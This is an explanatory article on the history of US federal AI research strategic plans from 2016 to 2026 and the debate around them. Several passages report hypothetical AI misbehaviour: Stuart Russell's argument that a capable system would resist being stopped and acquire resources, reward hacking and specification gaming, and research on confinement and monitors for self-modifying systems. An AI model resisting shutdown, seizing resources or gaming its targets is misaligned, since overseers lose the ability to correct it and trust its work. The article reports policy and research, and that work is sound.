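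The association thought that loss of control of an AI system was "no different" from loss of control of other autonomous systems. In separate comments, MIRI researcher Andrew Critch gave a reason to doubt this. Machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens, and he argued that nobody should develop a superintelligent machine that way. He recommended the habits of computer security, where teams spend much of their time trying to break their own systems. Engineers learned a good deal from bridge collapses and aircraft crashes. Their experience transfers well to AI failures that people can survive and study, but much less well to a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it.

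### The Research Plan on goals and self-modifying systems

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) treated long-term risk as a subject for research, without assessing how much it should worry policymakers. Strategy 4, on safety and security, lists four sources of difficulty. Two are ordinary problems of complex machinery: environments too varied to test exhaustively, and people who respond to a system in unpredictable ways. The other two are closer to what worried safety researchers. One is emergent behaviour, which can appear when a system keeps learning after its release and which its designers cannot easily predict. The other is goal misspecification, in which the goals programmed into a system differ from those its programmer intended.

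MIRI's submission quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, to explain why a small mismatch might matter a great deal. If a system's goal depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because the goal doesn't constrain them. If a cleaning robot's goal covers only dirt and time, the condition of the vase is one of the variables left out. A more capable system makes this worse because it finds more ways to sacrifice what its designers forgot in order to achieve what they specified. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both would help it finish its task.

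The last part of Strategy 4, headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", considers systems that might become capable of "recursive self-improvement", or substantial rewriting of their own software. The council asked for research on four things:

- architectures that monitor whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
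- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- value frameworks that provably survive the system's changes to itself.

These requests went well beyond present-day security and privacy. The council cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from General AI. The plan was still consistent with the Policy Report, whose third premise included research on longer-term capabilities. But the plan let individual agencies set their own research agendas, so no agency had to fund any of the four.

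The National Science and Technology Council (2019) reprinted the passage word for word under the Trump administration, in its update of *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. New text before it warned that attackers could make AI systems "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing", and that technical solutions "remain elusive". The council also asked for methods that would make the "containment of AI" safe and keep pace with AI's growing capability. The work it listed as new since 2016 was more practical: guidance on automated vehicles, three research programmes on attacks against AI, and a Defense Department commitment to lead in military ethics and AI safety. None of it was about value learning or self-modifying systems.

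The Biden administration rewrote the passage. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) refers to "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or by other means. It adds the danger that AI will become too entangled in daily life for anyone to predict the large-scale harm it might do. It also adds "specification gaming", where a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task, which is much the same as reward hacking.

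| | 2016 and 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Self-modifying systems may depart from their designers' goals | Existential risk, unpredictable entanglement and specification gaming |
| Response | Four specific lines of research | "additional research" |

The long-term passage in the 2023 update gives a stronger warning than the 2016 plan but is vaguer about what research is needed. It no longer mentions confinement, value learning or provable guarantees, though Strategy 4 elsewhere calls for formal verification, adversarial testing by trusted partners and metrics for "goal alignment". An agency looking for safety projects to fund needed a list like the one in the 2016 passage more in 2023 than in 2016.

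### What safety researchers and their critics wanted

MIRI called the Policy Report "very promising" and its recommendations on General AI reasonable. This was generous, given that the report advised officials not to let concerns about superintelligence drive policy. MIRI was pleased that the White House had discussed the subject substantively, and the reports called for research, which was MIRI's main request.

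The submissions that MIRI excerpted included one from Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which listed four topics it considered ready for funding: scalable oversight, reward hacking, value learning and "interruptibility", or removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argued that the market would not fill the funding gap, because commercial success pays for more research on capabilities and can leave work on safety, ethics and policy short of money. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested that public money could help researchers start early instead of reacting after something had gone wrong. Boeing's respondent gave one of the bluntest warnings, seeing "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in General AI.

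Others thought that even this much attention was a mistake. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI assume that machines can become sentient, whereas real AI works within the limits that people set. This is a poor answer to Russell, whose argument does not require sentience and is entirely about people setting those limits badly. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argued more carefully that nobody had quantified the risk, so officials should not talk as if it were known. Seven years later the White House also found long-term risks hard to quantify and concluded that they needed more research. Hagemann's advice about how officials should speak is sound, but a risk may be large even if nobody can measure it.

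The best argument for putting present harms first came from computer scientists. Sven Koenig, writing for a professional group of AI researchers, warned that exaggerated belief in AI's powers leads people to use it carelessly where it does not work, and that the resulting disappointment can cause a backlash against research. Researchers can also test whether a risk score is biased and whether a repair has worked, while in 2016 they had no superintelligent system on which to test methods of control. This supports the council's priorities but not the Policy Report's confidence about when General AI would arrive. A government could have dealt with biased software without settling that question.

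Bill Hibbard (2016) made the opposite complaint in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. The Policy Report said that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that OSTP knew it was understating AI's impact and wanted to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence for this, and the report's use of the word "extinct" counts against it.

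### Obama's own view

Obama discussed general AI with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, in an interview for an issue of WIRED that Obama guest-edited. According to MIT News, the magazine put the interview online on 12 October 2016, the same day as the Policy Report. Obama said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way" off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. In remarks that MIRI quoted, he said that if people could see it coming over three or five decades, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out". The council made the same argument, which also relied on a long warning.

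Obama stayed involved in AI policy after leaving office. An aide said he helped Biden's team with the 2023 executive order and pressed industry leaders on bias, discrimination and national security, Good Morning America reported. In his statement on the order, which Santa Cruz Works reproduced, he described the 2016 report as a framework for adapting to technological change. He accepted that extreme risks, such as a new strain of smallpox, deserved much of the attention, but was glad the administration was also considering problems that "could end up being far more common". He also said that a few people with almost no oversight had made most of the early decisions about social media, and that much of the damage was done before it became clear.

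By September 2026 Obama was more urgent. He told a private fundraising event that AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it", as Reuters reported in *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026). He urged Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, to begin a very public conversation about AI policy if the party won the House, and wanted the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for safety and the economy. He also wanted Democrats to work out where jobs would be lost and how to respond, according to the transcript quoted by the Associated Press. He still raised jobs alongside safety, as his administration had. But he now wanted a plan within two years, whereas in 2016 he had expected to leave General AI to later generations.

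## The research plan of 2016 and what followed it, to 2026

The two administrations after Obama's each reissued the 2016 Research Plan with additions, and federal officials began work on a replacement in 2025.

### How the task force chose what to fund

On 15 June 2016 the Subcommittee told the NITRD programme to write a national strategy for AI research. NITRD formed a task force under Lynne Parker, a division director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), and Jason Matheny, who ran the intelligence community's research agency. Ten other members came from bodies such as NASA, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency.

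The Subcommittee wanted federal money to go to areas in which industry was unlikely to invest. This reasoning comes from the economics of public goods. Once a company publishes a research result, its rivals can use it for free, so the company gains only part of the benefit and tends to spend too little on research. Government funding can make up the shortfall. The National Science and Technology Council cited Siri as an example. DARPA paid for research on software assistants that learn from experience. A start-up formed in 2007 to sell the technology, and Apple bought the company in 2010.

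To apply this test, officials have to predict what companies will pay for, and the task force sometimes guessed wrong. It said more research was needed on systems that can hold a real-time conversation and work out what the speaker wants. Companies have since spent enormous sums on such systems. The Siri example suggests a partial defence, since public money may matter most before a market is visible. But a plan based on this test needs frequent revision, because the division between public and private work changes.

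The council set seven priorities, which it called strategies:

1. Fund long-term AI research.
2. Develop ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Study the ethical, legal and societal effects of AI, and design systems that respect ethical and legal norms.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Build shared data sets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure AI systems with standards and benchmarks.
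7. Find out what research workforce the country needs.

The plan closed with two recommendations. The first was that agencies should work through NITRD on a framework for coordinating research under the first six strategies, and that NITRD should consider forming a working group on AI. The second was that NITRD should study the AI research workforce, on which no official data existed. The council said that new funding programmes might be necessary but did not ask for a particular sum.

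### Federal spending on AI research

The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in "AI-related technologies" in 2015. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) reported that this spending had since grown by more than 40 percent, which implies a total of at least $1.54 billion. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, said the government had spent "billions" on unclassified AI research in 2017. Either he was rounding up or officials were using more than one definition of AI research.

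The 2018 estimate is the latest that can safely be compared with the 2015 baseline. Under arrangements the National Science and Technology Council described in 2019, a working group reports AI spending in NITRD's annual supplement to the president's budget. NITRD sorts that research into defined programme areas, so the supplement's total may include projects that the looser 2015 category left out, or omit projects that it included. Both series omit classified work.

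In July 2026, the White House announced a much larger sum, more than $5 billion, for the Genesis Mission, a national programme on AI for science. This money is for applying AI to scientific research, not for research on AI itself. The same week, the president's top science official said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

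### From the Subcommittee to the Select Committee

The Subcommittee continued after the change of president and the end of its first charter in July 2017. On 10 May 2018, the Trump administration announced a new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and said the committee would direct the "existing" subcommittee, which would remain a community of practice for federal AI researchers.

Kratsios told the summit that the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and would not regulate pre-emptively. Obama's officials had also opposed broad regulation, so policy changed less than tone. The change in membership probably mattered more. The National Science and Technology Council chartered the Select Committee with seats for the heads of DARPA, NSF and the intelligence research agency, senior research officials at Commerce, Defense and Energy, and White House offices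 for security, budgets and science. It gave none to Labor, Education, Justice or the Council of Economic Advisers, although the co-chairs could add agencies. This group could move research money, but it had little expertise on the harms to workers and citizens that the 2016 reports had discussed.

By 2019, federal coordination of AI research had three levels. The Select Committee set priorities, and the Subcommittee carried out the committee's instructions and maintained the Research Plan. Below the Subcommittee, a NITRD working group of programme managers and technical experts coordinated projects. This structure is the best-documented effect of the 2016 plan, because the National Science and Technology Council wrote that it had created the structure to implement the plan's recommendation on coordination.

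The Select Committee also had the plan revised. A request for comments in September 2018 drew nearly 50 responses, and the working group was to draft the new version, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). No respondent asked the council to drop a strategy. This is limited support for the strategies, because many respondents were researchers and research organisations, who had little reason to argue against funding any kind of research.

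The update came out in June 2019. The council left the original text almost unchanged and added new material in shaded boxes above it. Many respondents had wanted closer work with industry, so the council added an eighth strategy on public-private partnerships. It deliberately left out regulation and the governance of AI. The 2016 plan had no comparable presidential order behind it, but four months before the update, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which directed agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets as far as their missions allowed.

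NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* sorted the agencies' work by strategy and by sector, and credited federal investment with "impactful breakthroughs". The report is useful as a catalogue but gives little evidence of the plan's influence, because the strategies were broad enough to cover almost any AI project and the agencies were describing their own work. For example, DARPA's "AI Next" campaign of September 2018 fits under the first strategy, but DARPA had been funding AI for decades and might well have started the campaign without the plan.

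### The 2020 Act and the 2023 update

Congress gave the planning a basis in statute with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. Its main requirements are:

- The president must run a National AI Initiative, with a coordinating office inside OSTP.
- An interagency committee must write a strategic plan for AI within two years and update it at least every three years. The plan must contain goals, priorities and metrics.
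- The Secretary of Commerce must set up an advisory committee of outside experts.
- NSF and OSTP must form a task force to study a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.

Before the Act, a president could have let the Research Plan lapse. The Act required the executive branch to keep a plan up to date, although Congress set no penalty for missing a deadline.

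The Biden administration published its update on 23 May 2023, almost five months after the Act's first deadline. The administration kept relevant text from both earlier versions, judged the eight existing strategies broadly valid, and added a ninth on international collaboration. A second progress report, covering 2020 to 2024, followed in July 2024. Two administrations had added to the original plan without removing a strategy, which made the list easy for agencies to agree on but gave them little help in deciding what to fund first.

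### What became of three of the strategies

**Ethical, legal and societal research (Strategy 3).** The 2016 task force wanted systems whose decisions people could interpret and check for bias. It also described designs for ethical behaviour. In one, a separate monitor checks whether each action the main system proposes is legal and ethical. In another, logical constraints rule out forbidden actions. The task force suggested training on hard moral cases, each labelled with an acceptable outcome.

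The nearest documented successor is a modest one, a National Science Foundation collaboration with the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed nonprofit, to study the social problems AI raises. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) listed it as new in November 2018. OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, from October 2022, is better known and addresses some of the same problems, but it is guidance on protecting the public from automated systems and does not fund research. It resembles Strategy 3 but does not clearly derive from it. AI companies now use separate programs to monitor their models, much as in the first design, but the task force had taken that idea from published research that the companies could also read.

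**Shared data and test environments (Strategy 5).** The task force worried that progress would suffer if only a few organisations held the valuable data. It wanted agencies to release data sets, contribute to open-source software and let outside researchers work with sensitive data inside secure test environments. It used as its model a Department of Homeland Security programme that shared data for research on cyber risk.

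The National AI Research Resource came to serve the same purpose. It is linked to the earlier work through the Select Committee, whose charter required it to increase outside researchers' access to federal data and computing, and then through the 2020 Act. NSF now leads a pilot of the resource. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, using contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors.

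The Research Plan deserves only part of the credit for the resource. The data side follows the plan fairly closely, but the plan mostly missed the shortage of computing power that made the resource necessary. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council noted that anyone could rent specialised hardware online, and it called the barriers to innovation in narrow AI "extremely low". Within a few years the largest models needed more computing power than a university could afford.

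**Standards and benchmarks (Strategy 6).** Since 1992, NIST had run the Text Retrieval Conference, in which research groups test search methods on the same data. More than 250 groups had taken part. Its face recognition tests dated from 1993. The task force cited both as models and asked for similar efforts in many more fields, with standards for areas including safety, security, privacy and tracing errors.

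NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as the 2020 Act had ordered. The framework descends only indirectly from the Research Plan. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. By August 2026 the centre had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it had also published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The centre continues NIST's tradition of independent testing, but it looks for dangerous capabilities as well as measuring performance.

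The task force wanted agencies to write AI standards into their purchasing requirements, so that companies would have a commercial reason to meet them. Ten years later, this suggestion remains largely untested, and the Wilson Center found that the public record did not yet show how agencies used the centre's findings when buying AI or making other decisions. Companies have much less reason to improve their products to meet a benchmark that no buyer relies on, though it can still inform researchers.

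### The replacement that has not appeared

The second Trump administration set out to rewrite the plan. On 29 April 2025 NITRD asked the public how to change the 2023 version so that the United States could be the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. Its stated aims were faster innovation, economic and national security, human flourishing and continued American dominance, and it asked for a focus on work that only the federal government could do over the next three to five years. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) contains 332 responses, compared with the 161 OSTP received in 2016. An earlier request in 2025, on a wider AI Action Plan, drew 10,068.

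ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, said that the plan had "always reflected the priorities of the administration". ITIF wanted the new version to focus on putting AI to use and on research linking a system's technical design to its performance. Its description of the plan is only partly right for the earlier versions. Each administration added its own emphasis, but the seven original strategies survived two changes of party, so a real rewrite in 2025 would have been the first.

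In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, led by OSTP. There was no sign of one by early December 2026. In late June 2026, NITRD's list of AI publications had nothing newer than the 2025 comments, and none of the releases OSTP posted between 22 May and 29 October was a research plan. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because OSTP's list omits at least one strategy that it did publish.

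The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, names AI and autonomy among its priorities. It fulfils a different legal duty from the research plan, under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and concerns military advantage and homeland defence. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that the strategy did not list open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, and wrote that the AI plan OSTP "still owes" would settle the matter. Stan almost certainly meant the research plan, which the Action Plan had assigned to OSTP thirteen months earlier.

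The 2020 Act also requires OSTP to produce the plan. The statutory deadline apparently passed in May 2026, three years after the 2023 update. The difficulty of writing a plan is unlikely to explain the delay. The Wilson Center found that the administration had done best on recommendations that a department could satisfy by issuing a document, and a research plan is a document. Kratsios, who now directs OSTP, had signed the 2019 update about nine months after the request for comments went out. More likely, the administration has not felt the need for a plan because it has had other ways to steer research, including its annual memorandum on research budgets and the Genesis Mission.

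Congress has applied little pressure. The Act remains in force, but it authorised research funding only through the 2025 fiscal year. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) held a hearing with Kratsios on 14 January, partly to prepare for renewing the Act, and asked what legislation would complement the Action Plan. The Wilson Center's audit, which covers events up to 27 August, records no renewal, so the effort seems to have produced no law by then. The Center suggests that Congress provide lasting authority and money.

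### Influence on other countries

In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council called its own 2016 plan "prescient" and wrote that countries around the world had "followed suit" with their own versions. It offered no evidence that any government had borrowed from the plan. Many countries did publish AI strategies after October 2016, but they were all responding to the same advances in machine learning, and some had started before the United States finished its plan. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee drafted its report in May 2016, and the House of Commons report came out in the same week as the American documents, too soon to have copied them.

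The most important case is China, whose State Council issued a national AI plan in July 2017, nine months after the Research Plan, with the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Both governments wanted long-term research, more trained specialists and technical standards. Chinese officials could easily have read the American documents, but these shared goals are weak evidence of American influence, because any government planning for AI would probably have listed them. Unlike the Research Plan, the Chinese plan set dated targets for the size of the AI industry.

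Earlier events suggest that China was not simply imitating the United States. It had already published a three-year AI programme in May 2016, the month the Subcommittee received its charter. Two months before that, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game with great prestige in China. It is reasonable to guess that American planning added to the sense of a race, but a stronger claim about its influence would need testimony from the people who drafted the Chinese plan, or passages in it that clearly follow the American text.
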